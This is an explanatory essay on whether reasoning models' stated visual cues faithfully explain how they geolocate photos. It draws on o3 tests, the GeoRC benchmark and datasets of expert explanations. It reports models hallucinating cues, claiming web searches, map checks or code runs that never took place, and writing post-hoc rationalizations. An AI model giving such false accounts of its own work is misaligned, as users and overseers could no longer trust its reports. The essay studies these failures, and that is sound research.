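# Do the visual cues that reasoning models cite explain how they locate photos?

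## What does it mean for a model's explanation of a photo's location to be faithful?

Photo geolocation is the task of working out where a photo was taken from what it shows. People have long used it to test claims. Frederick Cook said he had climbed Denali in 1906 and offered a photo of the summit as proof. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that locating the photo on a different mountain helped to discredit him. Today anyone can use a vision-language model (VLM) for this task. A VLM takes images and text as input and answers in text.

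*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a test of o3, a VLM that OpenAI released in April 2025. That month Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, gave o3 a photo of a beach, and it correctly answered Marina State Beach, in Monterey, California. Its stated reasons were tan sand, medium surf, a sparse foredune (the low first ridge of dunes behind a beach), a kite with a "U.S.-style" motif, and a thick grey sky typical of California in winter. Readers doubted that these cues could be enough. Some suspected that o3 had taken the location from the image file's metadata, Piper's internet address or her earlier conversations, though Alexander then got some comparable results on his own photos after removing their metadata.

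Even with hidden data ruled out, o3's explanation doesn't show how it singled out Marina. o3 wrote that "Sand hue and grain size match many California state-park beaches", but a feature that many beaches share cannot identify one of them. Perhaps o3 combined the sand and the sky with finer details that it did not list. Or perhaps it reached Marina another way, such as by an overall resemblance to photos in its training data, and then listed features that fitted. The list would then be a post-hoc rationalization, an explanation composed afterwards to justify the guess. Alexander leaned towards the first possibility and thought that o3 seemed to be using cues a person could understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of sky and water. A reader's test that he later published in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* suggested that o3 did best at places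 tourists photograph a lot. Alexander noticed that Piper's beach is one of these places, which o3 did not mention in its explanation.

### Cues, players and models

A cue is a visible feature of a photo that gives information about where it was taken. The people who know most about cues play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Google Street View scenes on a map and score more the closer they get. Talreja and colleagues collected written explanations from three top players, who most often cited infrastructure, such as utility poles and bollards (short roadside posts), followed by vegetation and architecture. They also used terrain, climate, geology, vehicles and the language on signs. Players memorize much of this. Sam Patterson, a competitive player quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (2025), keeps a flashcard deck with hundreds of entries on features such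 as road lines, power poles and licence plates.

Some of the best cues in the game come from how Google made the images rather than from the place itself. Google photographed different countries with different generations of camera, and Patterson can recognize India from the image quality alone. In Nigeria and Tunisia a second car follows the Street View car, and in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania the stitching software left rifts in the sky. These cues don't help with a holiday snap like Piper's, but they show that a guess can rest on something no traveller would think to mention. A model trained on large numbers of images could in principle pick up similar regularities.

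o3 is a reasoning model, that is, a model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 can also crop, zoom and rotate a picture in the middle of that reasoning and then carry on with the altered image in view. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, followed one such run, on a photo he had taken outside a bar in El Granada, California: a house with a white picket fence, some parked cars, hills behind. o3 worked for almost seven minutes. It cropped the area around a licence plate, decided that the plate looked Californian, and went on cropping and comparing. At the end it printed a table of four clues (plate, plants and weather, cottages, hills) and guessed Cambria, about 200 miles off, with "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" as its next choice.

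In that run, the plate comes first in the final table, but o3 had already proposed the central Californian coast, "like Cambria or Morro Bay", in the passage before its first crop, based on poppies, olive trees and hills. The plate may have confirmed the state, but it is very unlikely to have suggested it. Willison counted 25 crops and found that number "a little performative", and OpenAI lists redundant image manipulation among the method's limitations. A crop shows that the model had a closer view of something, but not that the closer view affected its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment on this with other models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to include images in their reasoning. Altering those images barely changed the models' answers, whereas altering the written steps changed them considerably.

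o3 itself is on its way out. OpenAI has withdrawn it from ChatGPT and, by OpenAI's published schedule, will shut it off for developers on 11 December 2026, with a model called GPT-6.1 Sol as the recommended replacement. "o3-class" is therefore a label for a level of skill: it covers reasoning models that accept images and can place most ordinary outdoor photos within a few hundred kilometres, whoever made them. Newer does not have to mean better here. On a set of 200 photos, Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), measured a median error of 83 km for o3, against 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. A finding about how o3 explains itself may thus fail to carry over to its successors, just as the accuracy did.

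### Three texts that can pass for the explanation

When someone says that a model "explained" its guess, the word may refer to any of three texts.

The reasoning trace is everything the model writes before its answer. Users of closed models rarely see it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, and OpenAI's current developer guide describes the same policy for the GPT-6 models.

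Users see a summary instead of the reasoning trace. Because the summary is written in the first person, it is easy to mistake for the trace. According to OpenAI's account, the passages that Willison unfolded under "Thought for 6m 48s" must have been a summary. Summarizing can omit a cue or make it more prominent than it was in the trace.

The explanation proper is addressed to the user and comes either with the answer or afterwards on request. Willison's table of four clues came with the answer. Alexander asked o3 afterwards how it had known the elevation of a plain in one of his test photos, and it cited the grass and the sky.

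Even a full trace would not record how the model got from pixels to a place name. Willison's summary opens with o3's statement that it cannot see images and will have to rely on metadata, but the next passage describes the house and the fence. Still, a cue written in the trace can affect the answer, because the model takes its earlier words as input. A reason written after the answer cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of eight open VLMs on general questions about pictures, found that explanations written after the answer tracked the objects that had influenced it more closely than reasoning written before it did.

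Piper's method offers a rough way to check the explanations a model gives when asked. She built a very long prompt for o3 by asking it, after each wrong guess, how it could have avoided the mistake, and adding its advice to the prompt. Many people credited the prompt with the good results. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3’s GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, thought that o3 did much worse without it, but allowed that he might be overstating its importance. Goedecke compared the long prompt with a plain one on 200 photos. The median error was 102 km with the long prompt and 83 km with the plain one, and the number of guesses within 25 km was nearly the same (59 and 58). He concluded that models "will happily make up stories for you about their own reasoning processes". His conclusion goes a little further than his results support, since o3 could have diagnosed a weakness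 correctly and still been unable to act on the advice. But one would expect the long prompt to improve the results somewhat if o3's accounts of its errors were accurate and usable, and Goedecke found no improvement.

### Four questions about a cited cue

Researchers on explainable AI commonly distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, because a correct argument exists whether or not the model used it.

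A cue is cited if the model's explanation names it as evidence. A cited cue is grounded if it is present in the photo, and diagnostic if it distinguishes some places from others. The literature does not always separate these properties from faithfulness. For example, *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" to mean that each step of a model's reasoning is grounded in the image, but a model could score perfectly on that measure even if its guesses did not depend on that reasoning.

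So there are four things to ask about any cue that a model cites:

- Is it in the photo?
- Does it point to the place claimed?
- Did it affect the guess?
- Does the explanation omit anything that mattered more?

How strongly a cue points to a place depends on which other place it is being compared with. For two candidate places, A and B, seeing the cue multiplies the odds of A against B by the share of photos from A that show it divided by the share of photos from B that show it. A grey winter sky might have a ratio well above 1 for Marina against Miami, but about 1 for Marina against the next beach up the coast, so it wouldn't help distinguish those two beaches. Weak cues can add up if they are independent. Ten such cues with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by about 59,000. But o3's list for Piper's beach has fewer than ten cues, and they are far from independent, since the surf,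 the sand and the dunes are all typical of the same sort of coast.

A cue's effect on the guess is measured by a different comparison, between the model's answer with the cue and the answer it would have given without it. The two comparisons can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a photo of a country road shows a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap. According to an expert statement in *GeoRC*, posts like this are found in Austria and the countries of the former Yugoslavia. A model guesses Slovenia, assigns that answer a probability of 80 per cent, and cites the bollard.

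The bollard is in the photo, so the cited cue is grounded. It is also diagnostic, because it rules out most of the world and fits Slovenia, though it does not distinguish Slovenia from Austria or Croatia. A GeoGuessr player would accept the explanation. But with the bollard painted out, the model still gives Slovenia 79 per cent. The photo also shows a place-name sign far down the road, a few pixels high, which the explanation never mentioned. With the sign painted out and the bollard left in, Slovenia falls to 30 per cent and Austria becomes the top answer. Painting out both gives the same result as painting out only the sign. The explanation therefore passes on the first two questions but fails on the other two, because the bollard had almost no effect, with or without the sign, and the explanation left out the sign, which had a large effect.

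An explanation can also be faithful when the reasoning it describes is wrong. Another model might guess Slovenia for a photo taken in Austria because it has learned, incorrectly, that only Slovenia has black-capped bollards. If it cites the bollard, its explanation is faithful, since painting out the bollard would change its guess. That explanation is more useful than the first model's for finding out what went wrong.

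In practice, an explanation will seldom be completely faithful or completely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is and for which kinds of input. For photo location, the answer might be that four of six cited cues had some effect on the guess, or that a model's explanations are reliable for street scenes but poor for beaches. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. GeoGuessr experts can judge whether a bollard is present and what it indicates, but to learn whether it affected the model's guess, they would have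 to change the photo and run the model again.

### When the model is better than its checker

The faithfulness of an explanation matters mainly when the person checking the guess is no better than the model at locating photos, since a stronger player could work out the place independently. Even skilled players may not be better than o3. Willison reported that Patterson, a master-level player just below the top division, narrowly lost to it over five rounds. o3 guessed closer in only two of the rounds, but by enough to win on points. Most people who give a photo to a chatbot are far weaker players than Patterson, so they can only read the explanation and check whether the cited cues hold up.

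If the bollard, the road markings and the language on the signs really do point to Slovenia, they are good evidence for Slovenia however the model reached its answer. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to learn the game, but it requires the cited cues to be enough to identify the location. In Piper's case they narrow it only to a stretch of the Californian coast. The reader has to take the choice of one named beach on trust, and an unfaithful explanation doesn't help in deciding when to do so. A checker who objects that Austria has the same bollards has found a real weakness only if the guess depended on the bollard. If it depended on a sign the model didn't mention, she may reject a correct answer for an irrelevant reason.

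An unfaithful explanation can be useful by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. A photo-locating model's explanations could help users in the same way if they happened to look thinner whenever the guess was bad. For Piper's beach, the explanation was thin but the guess was right, which is a small piece of evidence against counting on this.

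The risk is greatest when people act on the reasons a model gives. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. With photos, the usual reason to act on an explanation is privacy. Talreja and colleagues point out that good explanations would let people protect themselves by obscuring the details that reveal a location. But if a model says it located a photo from a bollard when it actually used a sign, blurring the bollard won't hide the location.

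## Are the cited details in the photo?

Whether a cited cue is in the photo should be the easiest of the four questions to answer, because anyone can look. Talreja and colleagues gave each model a Street View scene and asked for the country, the city and a detailed account of the evidence, without access to a search engine, map or other tool. They then examined the explanations that scored lowest against lists of cues written by GeoGuessr champions. These explanations contained four kinds of error, two of which did not involve invented details.

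### What the weak explanations got wrong

Geographic misattribution means tying a cue to one country when several share it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a road in Czechia, picked out a white roadside post with a tall orange reflector and called it "the most definitive piece of evidence". It settled on rural Germany, where it believed that design was standard. The post is in the photo, but the model treated it as more diagnostic than it is. The champions usually kept several countries in mind and used later cues to choose between them. The model's explanation might still be faithful, if the post did lead it to choose Germany.

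Another error is to cite a true detail that gives almost no information about the place, which the researchers call axiomatic irrelevance. Llama 3.2, a small open model, wrote of an Australian scene that the sky was blue with white clouds, "consistent with the climate of Victoria". Such a sky is also consistent with the climate of most other places.

The third kind, and the most important here, is hallucination, in which the model describes something the photo does not support. For a photo taken in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a large industrial complex in the distance, identified it as a particular sugar company's plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt, and added that the camera stood west of the Nile. GPT-5 placed a Swiss lane in France, citing among other things a blue plaque with "PRIVÉ"-style lettering. Talreja and colleagues describe the hallucinations as often severe, and mention buildings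 labelled as industrial complexes from another country and road signs said to carry text in a particular language.

The last kind is false tool use, in which a model claims to have used a tool it could not access. Qwen 3, also given the Australian scene, wrote that it had examined Google Earth and placed the scene in New Zealand's Canterbury region, near Featherston. Canterbury is on the South Island and Featherston is on the North Island, so checking a map would have exposed the contradiction.

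Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation of a photo from Ukraine shows how these errors can build on one another. The model took "very faint and blurry" writing on a bus stop for Cyrillic, then read it as "ЗОЛОТО...", which it interpreted as the start of Zolotonosha, a town in central Ukraine. Finally, it wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, and named a street in a nearby village. The country was right, but a reader would think that the case for the village had grown stronger at each step, when the model's only evidence was the blurred writing and whatever else was in the scene.

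### Small cues and typical cues

Many of the champions' cues are tiny. In one scene they used snow poles far down the road and faint long dashes at the road's edge, which they regard as exclusive to Norway because Sweden's dashes are short. In another they used the black back of a distant road sign in Brazil, and in a third the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama. The models, including the best commercial ones, left such details out of their explanations and mostly cited features that fill a large part of the picture.

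Talreja and colleagues suspect that a VLM loses the details when it converts a photo into a limited set of numerical codes, which it does before writing anything. It may also shrink the photo first. To test this, they gave Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, the same scenes at 2880 by 1546 pixels and at 256 by 256. The smaller version has about 68 times fewer pixels, and a pole 10 pixels wide becomes less than one pixel wide. At the smaller size, Gemma's guess changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv for one scene and from Vermont to the Cotswolds for the other. In the second scene, it cited a standard American stop sign at full size but a distant "red traffic bollard" in the small version.

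This is weak evidence about larger models, because the experiment used only two scenes and one small model, and it shrank the photos far more than a commercial system would need to. Gemma also still cited power lines in the shrunken North Dakota scene but assigned them to another part of the world, so the cues did not simply drop out. And a detail missing from an explanation may still have affected the model's guess. But the experiment does show that a model with too little detail keeps naming cues, with no drop in confidence that a reader would notice.

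A model is likely to name cues that are typical of the place it has guessed. The researchers observed that in low-scoring explanations, the model jumps straight to the conclusion and uses the later steps to rationalize it. This is a natural failing in a system trained to continue text. Once a model has settled on Germany, sentences about German roadside posts are probable continuations, whether or not it has made out a post. It doesn't need a photo to write them. As a control, the researchers told a language model only the country and city and had it list cues. These lists overlapped with the champions' far more than lists for randomly chosen other places did.

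A cited cue can be in the photo by luck. Suppose 70 per cent of Philippine street scenes contain a concrete utility pole (an invented figure). A model that correctly guesses the Philippines and then mentions concrete poles without having noticed any will be right about them 70 per cent of the time. In those cases, anyone checking the photo will count the cue as grounded. The share of grounded cues therefore overstates how much the model saw, especially when its guess is right. Cues cited without being noticed are easier to detect when the guess is wrong, because features typical of Egypt, for example, are less likely to appear in a photo of India.

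### Checks that never took place

There is no count of o3's invented checks, but Piper's long prompt, which Astral Codex Ten printed in full, is some evidence of them. It includes the line "You tend to imagine you checked satellite imagery and got confirmation". Piper also tells o3 that it cannot reach Google Maps or satellite imagery and, partly in capitals, that it has not looked at any images yet and must not claim otherwise. She assembled the prompt from o3's own advice, so the line may describe something she observed or only repeat what o3 wrote about itself. Goedecke's results are a reason to discount o3's account of itself. Still, Piper repeats the ban insistently, which suggests that she had met the problem more than once.

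The research group Transluce found a similar problem outside geography. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, o3 answered more questions correctly than the older o1 (0.59 against 0.47) but had about twice the hallucination rate (0.33 against 0.16). A partial explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, according to the system card as quoted by Willison. If this also holds for photos, a longer list of cues from o3 would contain more true cues and more invented ones.

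*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives numbers, though for other models. Its evaluators showed several models 44 photos with the instruction "Guess the location" and web search off, then had a language model check the reasoning for claims to have searched. They did the same with questions about obscure facts and about where things are relative to each other in a picture.

| Share of reasoning texts that claim a search | Photo location | Obscure facts | Spatial questions |
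|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 63.6% | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(For Gemini 2.5 Pro on photos the evaluators write "around 75%" in their text, but their table has 64.8.)

On obscure facts, the newer Gemini claimed a search far less often than its predecessor, although that figure comes from a single run of 39 questions. On photos, it claimed one almost as often. This may be because people who locate photos do run reverse image searches and check maps, and they write about doing so, which gives a model plenty of such text to imitate. The Gemini figures also come from summaries of the reasoning, and a summary could turn "one could search for this" into a search that happened. OpenAI's closed models, including o3 and GPT-5, supplied no reasoning that the evaluators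 could examine, so the table doesn't show whether they would also claim searches.

The evaluators saw a similar problem with cropping. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned processing the image in 42.6 per cent of cases, and models sometimes described making a crop and then cited details that might not be visible even after zooming in. However, o3 can crop pictures, so it may have zoomed in when its reasoning says it did. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of general visual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave links to crops that did not exist, especially when the experimenters had given it misleading reasoning to start from.

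One remedy is to let the model make the checks it would otherwise invent. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) describes a system that guesses from the picture, then revises the guess using external evidence gathered with tools, and reports that this suppresses hallucinations. At least a real search leaves a record that a reader can compare with the model's account of what it found.

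### What an invented cue proves

Suppose a model guesses the right country and cites a sign that is not in the photo. Its explanation is wrong about at least that cue, because the sign as described can't have led it from the photo to the guess. The model may well have guessed first and made up the evidence later, but the missing sign doesn't prove that it did.

The model may have responded to something in the photo but described it wrongly. The bus stop in Ukraine had blurred marks that may have looked enough like Cyrillic to shift the guess towards Ukraine, even if nobody could have read "ЗОЛОТО" in them. In that case, the explanation points to the right part of the photo but overstates what can be seen there. Gemma's red bollard may be a similar error, if it was the stop sign reduced to a few red pixels. Testing whether the blurred marks affected the guess would require painting over them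 and checking whether the guess changed.

An invented cue can still cause a model's guess. If Gemini 2.5 Pro described the sugar plant before settling on Egypt, the description may have determined the answer. The explanation would then be faithful, even though the plant exists only in the model's text. If Gemini had already settled on Egypt, the description did not affect the guess. The finished explanation reads the same in both cases, so a hallucinated cue shows that the explanation misdescribes the photo, but not whether it also misdescribes how the model reached its guess.

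Invented searches are harder to interpret charitably, because a search that never ran can't have confirmed anything. At best, the model recalled something from its training, such as the names of villages around Zolotonosha, and called that a search. The recalled information may have helped, but a reader who takes it for an independent check will count the model's guess twice, the second time as confirmation.

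### Why nobody has a good count

No one seems to have published how often 2026 models invent visual cues when explaining a location, though newer tests measure related problems. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, put 23 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, into an offline copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and walk. They sorted failures into vision, navigation and tool use. In a case study of four models, poor navigational reasoning was the most common failure, appearing in 60 to 80 per cent of failed attempts. Because this analysis covers only failures, it would miss an invented cue beside a correct answer. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems for "right-answer-wrong-logic", but it measures faithfulness as agreement with human-written lists of cues.

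An automatic checker would have to look at the photo, and Talreja and colleagues built one that does, hoping to catch hallucinations. They gave a large open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the photo and one statement from the explanation at a time, and it answered TRUE or FALSE. A second model, which read only text, compared the whole explanation with a champion's list and scored it on precision (how far the champion's list supports the explanation's points) and recall (how far the explanation's points cover the champion's). The researchers then multiplied the precision by the share of statements marked TRUE. For example, if the text model gave a precision of 60 and the VLM accepted five of seven statements, the precision fell to about 43.

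They compared the results with human experts' scores for the same explanations. On explanations written by models, the image-reading judge was off by an average of 24.00 points out of 100, while a text-only judge was off by 12.54. The text-only judge was also closer on the champions' own lists, where it was off by 12.06 points and the image-reading judge by 16.97.

The photo check does not explain the whole difference, because the two judges also matched points differently. The text-only judge compared them one by one, whereas the image-reading judge matched them all in a single request to save computation. The image-reading judge's scores were on average about 7 points higher than the human ones. Since the photo check can only lower a score, the excess must come from the matching.

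The check has weaknesses, though. A statement counts as TRUE only if everything in it is present in the photo, so a sentence that correctly mentions coconut palms and bamboo fails if it also mentions a doubtful mango tree. Statements that only name a country always count as TRUE, whichever country they name. A VLM checker may also miss the same distant snow poles as the model it is checking.

A deeper problem is that the human experts were scoring how well the model's list of cues agreed with the champion's. A cue the champion didn't mention would earn nothing, whether it was in the photo or invented. A judge can therefore match the experts' scores very well without being able to tell real cues from invented ones.

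*Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses an object detector as part of a training reward. A program extracts the things an explanation names, and the detector gives each a confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is in the photo. The reward is the average confidence multiplied by the overlap with a reference explanation, which is the number of things both name divided by the number that either names. Suppose a model names four things, with confidences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the reference names three, two of them the same. The average is 0.55, the overlap is two fifths, and the reward is 0.22. Even with a confidence of 1 for all four, the reward would be only 0.4, so this measure also penalizes real cues that the reference leaves out. A detector is also better suited to confirming that there is a utility pole than to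 confirming the arrangement of insulators that marks it as Brazilian.

Using several judges doesn't settle the matter, because they disagree. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which deals with satellite and aerial images, three AI judges assessed the same models. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate at 45, 50 and 56 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was very slightly lower than the older GPT-4o's when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but about 5 percentage points higher when GPT-5.2 was.

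## How do human experts explain their guesses?

Researchers usually judge a model's list of cues by comparing it with an expert's list. GeoGuessr players are an obvious choice of expert because many of them already explain their guesses to one another in videos and on forums. Talreja and colleagues chose three expert players for the GeoRC benchmark. One of them, Radu Casapu, won the 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup, and the other two are in the top 0.01 per cent of players.

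### A road in Argentina

In one GeoRC scene, the expert starts with the double yellow lines down the middle of the road, which many countries in the Americas use. The expert then looks at the utility poles. Some are wooden, with a horizontal crossbar, small diagonal supports and three insulators on top, a style that is most common in the United States and Canada but also found in Argentina. There is also a plain round concrete pole, a type common in some European countries and in Argentina. The expert infers Argentina from the mixture.

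The expert then looks for a region within the country. A distant house has wooden elements and a sloped roof, like a European chalet, and in Argentina such houses are typical of areas with alpine tourism. The expert names the Sierras de Córdoba, in the centre of the country, and the Andes around Bariloche, in Patagonia. Low trees such as mesquites suggest a fairly dry place, which fits the Sierras de Córdoba, as does a ridge to the east. The expert concludes that Argentina is "100%" certain and the Córdoba mountains are likely, but adds that the angles of the ridge and the road fit Provincial Route 1 in the neighbouring province of San Luis.

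Neither kind of pole is enough on its own to identify Argentina, and the expert says so for each. The inference works because few countries have both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, based its argument for Germany mainly on a single roadside post. The expert also leaves out details that wouldn't help, such as the sky.

Even someone who has never played the game can look for the two kinds of pole, but the last steps are harder to check because they rely on information outside the picture. The expert needed the game's compass to know that the ridge lay to the east, and a map to compare the angles. Talreja and colleagues acknowledge that their experts sometimes used both, and that the models they tested had neither.

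### What the champions cite

The three experts wrote 800 chains for 500 scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. The scenes come from popular GeoGuessr maps, whose makers pick random coordinates and take the nearest Street View image, so places Google has not photographed are missing. The experts also co-wrote the paper and helped set the rules for writing a chain, so they are not neutral about what makes a good one.

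Under those rules, experts should describe each feature and say roughly where it occurs. For example, an expert should describe a post's reflector and black cap instead of writing "this is an Austria bollard", which a reader could not check. The rules also encourage experts to admit when a cue is weak, such as a road in poor condition, which helps only slightly.

To see which cues the experts relied on, the researchers had a language model sort every point in the experts' chains into at most three categories. Infrastructure received 941 labels and vegetation 797, together 44 per cent of the total. Architecture (404), terrain (388) and climate (383) followed. What players call "meta" ranked sixth, with 308 labels. It covers the Street View car, the camera quality, and where and when Google took its pictures. Language (218), vehicles (212), geology (189) and culture (84) received fewer labels.

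One expert's chain for a scene in Bangladesh relies heavily on meta. The expert notes green vegetation and flooded fields, infers that Google's car passed during the summer monsoon, and recalls that Google photographed the Rajshahi and Rangpur divisions in that season. The flooded fields are visible in the photo, but only someone who knows Google's schedule could use them to narrow the location to Rajshahi or Rangpur.

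### Videos, forums and game records

Other researchers have gathered explanations that players had already given for their own purposes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAVIG*, built a dataset called NaviClues from the videos of five YouTubers who talk while they play. One of them, zi8gzag, sees single yellow road lines and the language on the signs and thinks of Asia. Large spikes on top of the concrete poles leave him with Japan and Korea, and black and yellow guardrails rule out Japan. The nouns that turn up most often in the players' reasoning include roads, cars and poles, along with the plates, signs and houses that carry writing. (A count of nouns can't show whether "car" means a local car or Google's.)

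The researchers kept 1,120 of 2,637 images after dropping games in which players could move around or had a time limit under 30 seconds, transcripts shorter than 100 words, and guesses more than about 575 km off. Because spoken commentary is messy, they gave GPT-4o each image, its transcript and the correct location, and had it rewrite the commentary. They told GPT-4o to begin "without revealing that you know the exact location" and to adopt an exploratory tone.

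The effect is easiest to see in a reasoning chain about Easter Island. It begins with stone figures on a grassy hillside above the sea, "suggesting a coastal location", then mentions sparse vegetation and an isolated setting. It names the statues as Moai only after that, and concludes that the photo was taken in Chile. Anyone who can name a Moai would have located the photo before the first of these steps. The player may have had good reasons for the guess, but the dataset contains a post-hoc rationalization that the researchers had a model write.

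*GeoExplain* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 40,350 explanations for 5,459 locations from Reddit, where players discuss GeoGuessr's daily challenges. The posts are around 200 characters long and often candid. One player notices election posters for "presidente municipal", where Peru would have "alcalde provincial", sees that the sun is in the south, and decides on Mexico. The player admits to not having found Valle de Santiago on the map and guessing near Mexico City.

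The GeoExplain dataset excludes locations near famous landmarks, explanations not written in English, and guesses that scored under 4,000 out of 5,000 points. It also excludes explanations that relied on living nearby or having played the same round before. This makes sense for a dataset about reasoning from pictures, but "I live near there" may be the most faithful explanation in the whole thread. Leaving out such posts makes players' guesses look more dependent on visible evidence than they are. Players also wrote their explanations after the game had shown them how far off they were, so hindsight could have shaped what they mentioned.

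The largest collection of human guesses has the fewest explanations relative to its size, because each response records where someone guessed but not why. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, ran a free guessing game from June 2022 and published its records as GeoComp: about 25 million responses from 740,000 users at nearly 4 million locations. They write that users annotated each location thousands of times or more, but their totals average about six responses per location.

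To collect explanations, Song and colleagues chose 500 locations of moderate difficulty, and three gaming enthusiasts jointly wrote a reasoning chain for each, "based on geo-tagged locations". That phrase suggests that the enthusiasts knew the answers. In the published example, they cite a red-tiled roof, yellow walls, solar panels and a red mailbox, and conclude that the photo was probably taken in Aumont, France. None of these cues could identify Aumont, as one would expect if the enthusiasts started with the name and worked backwards. Talreja and colleagues criticize some GeoComp chains for including cosmetic remarks that do not distinguish between places, and this example includes such remarks about dense trees and green lawns.

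Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, introduced EarthWhere, a benchmark that in part requires a location down to the street. They collected 503 videos in English and Chinese in which people work out where a picture was taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and proposed the key clues, and seven PhD students checked each clue against the footage. This produced 861 clues for 310 images, fewer than three per image. The researchers removed the inferences so that the same feature could support different lines of reasoning. A typical entry is "left-hand traffic", without the countries this rules out. The clues also don't record the order in which people used them. EarthWhere and NaviClues share at least one source, the YouTuber GeoPeter.

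The datasets differ in who put the reasons into words, and in whether that writer already knew the answer.

| Dataset | Places explained | Who worded the reasons | Did they know the location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviClues | 1,120 | GPT-4o, from players' speech | Yes |
| GeoExplain | 5,459 | Players on Reddit | Usually |
| GeoComp | 500 | Three enthusiasts together | Apparently |
| EarthWhere | 310 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked by students | Yes |
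| GeoRC | 500 | Three champions, separately | Apparently not |

The evidence that GeoRC's champions did not know the answers is indirect. They named the right country in 90 to 97 per cent of cases, and people who knew the answers would not have missed any. A few of their reasoning chains therefore probably argue for the wrong country.

### Chains written by models

Two other datasets, GRE30K and MP16-Reason (both 2025), contain no explanations from players. According to Talreja and colleagues, o3 wrote the reasoning chains in GRE30K and three VLMs wrote those in MP16-Reason, both for photos from MP-16, a collection of 4.7 million web images. The datasets' developers use the chains to train models, and also use those in GRE30K to evaluate them. Qian and colleagues say MP16-Reason is limited to country- or city-level locations.

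Such chains may be good training material, since it hardly matters who wrote them if a model locates photos better after learning from them. They work less well as a standard for judging explanations. Suppose that o3 tends to cite the climate and overlook the insulators on utility poles. Its reference chains will then mention the climate but not the insulators, so a model with the same habit will agree with the reference, while a model that cites the insulators will lose marks. Any mistake that models have in common will look like a correct answer, and o3 itself will do well if someone tests it this way, because it wrote the reference.

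Keeping only the chains that end at the right place doesn't solve this, because a model that has already picked the right country can fill its list with features typical of that country. Two models may then agree only because they were trained on the same text about it.

Using human sources does not guarantee independence either. GPT-4o chose the words in NaviClues. In EarthWhere, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the clues and the students mainly accepted or rejected them, so a clue that Gemini overlooked would probably have stayed missing. Qian and colleagues then scored Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, against those clues. Two other datasets avoid free explanations. According to Talreja and colleagues, GeoReasoner (2024) uses a model to fit clues posted by gaming communities into a fixed question format, and GeoChain (2025) uses the same 21 questions for every image. Of these datasets, GeoRC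 has the best claim to independence because its experts looked at the scenes and wrote the chains themselves.

### Do experts know why they guessed?

The champions' chains may not be a record of how they found the place. Talreja and colleagues ask for chains that follow "the actual thought process of the expert", but some of their other rules conflict with this. An expert who spots a Paraná pine is supposed to describe enough of the tree for a beginner to pick it out. But a champion may recognize the tree on sight, and the features in the description may have played no separate part in that.

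Under another rule, experts must not refer to themselves, so "The grass reminds me of X" should become "The grass is typical of X". This turns a report of the expert's thinking into a claim about grass. If the expert did go by a resemblance, only the forbidden sentence would explain the guess faithfully. The researchers seem aware of this gap. They leave their experts' tacit knowledge and introspection to future work, which they suggest would help in studying post-hoc rationalization.

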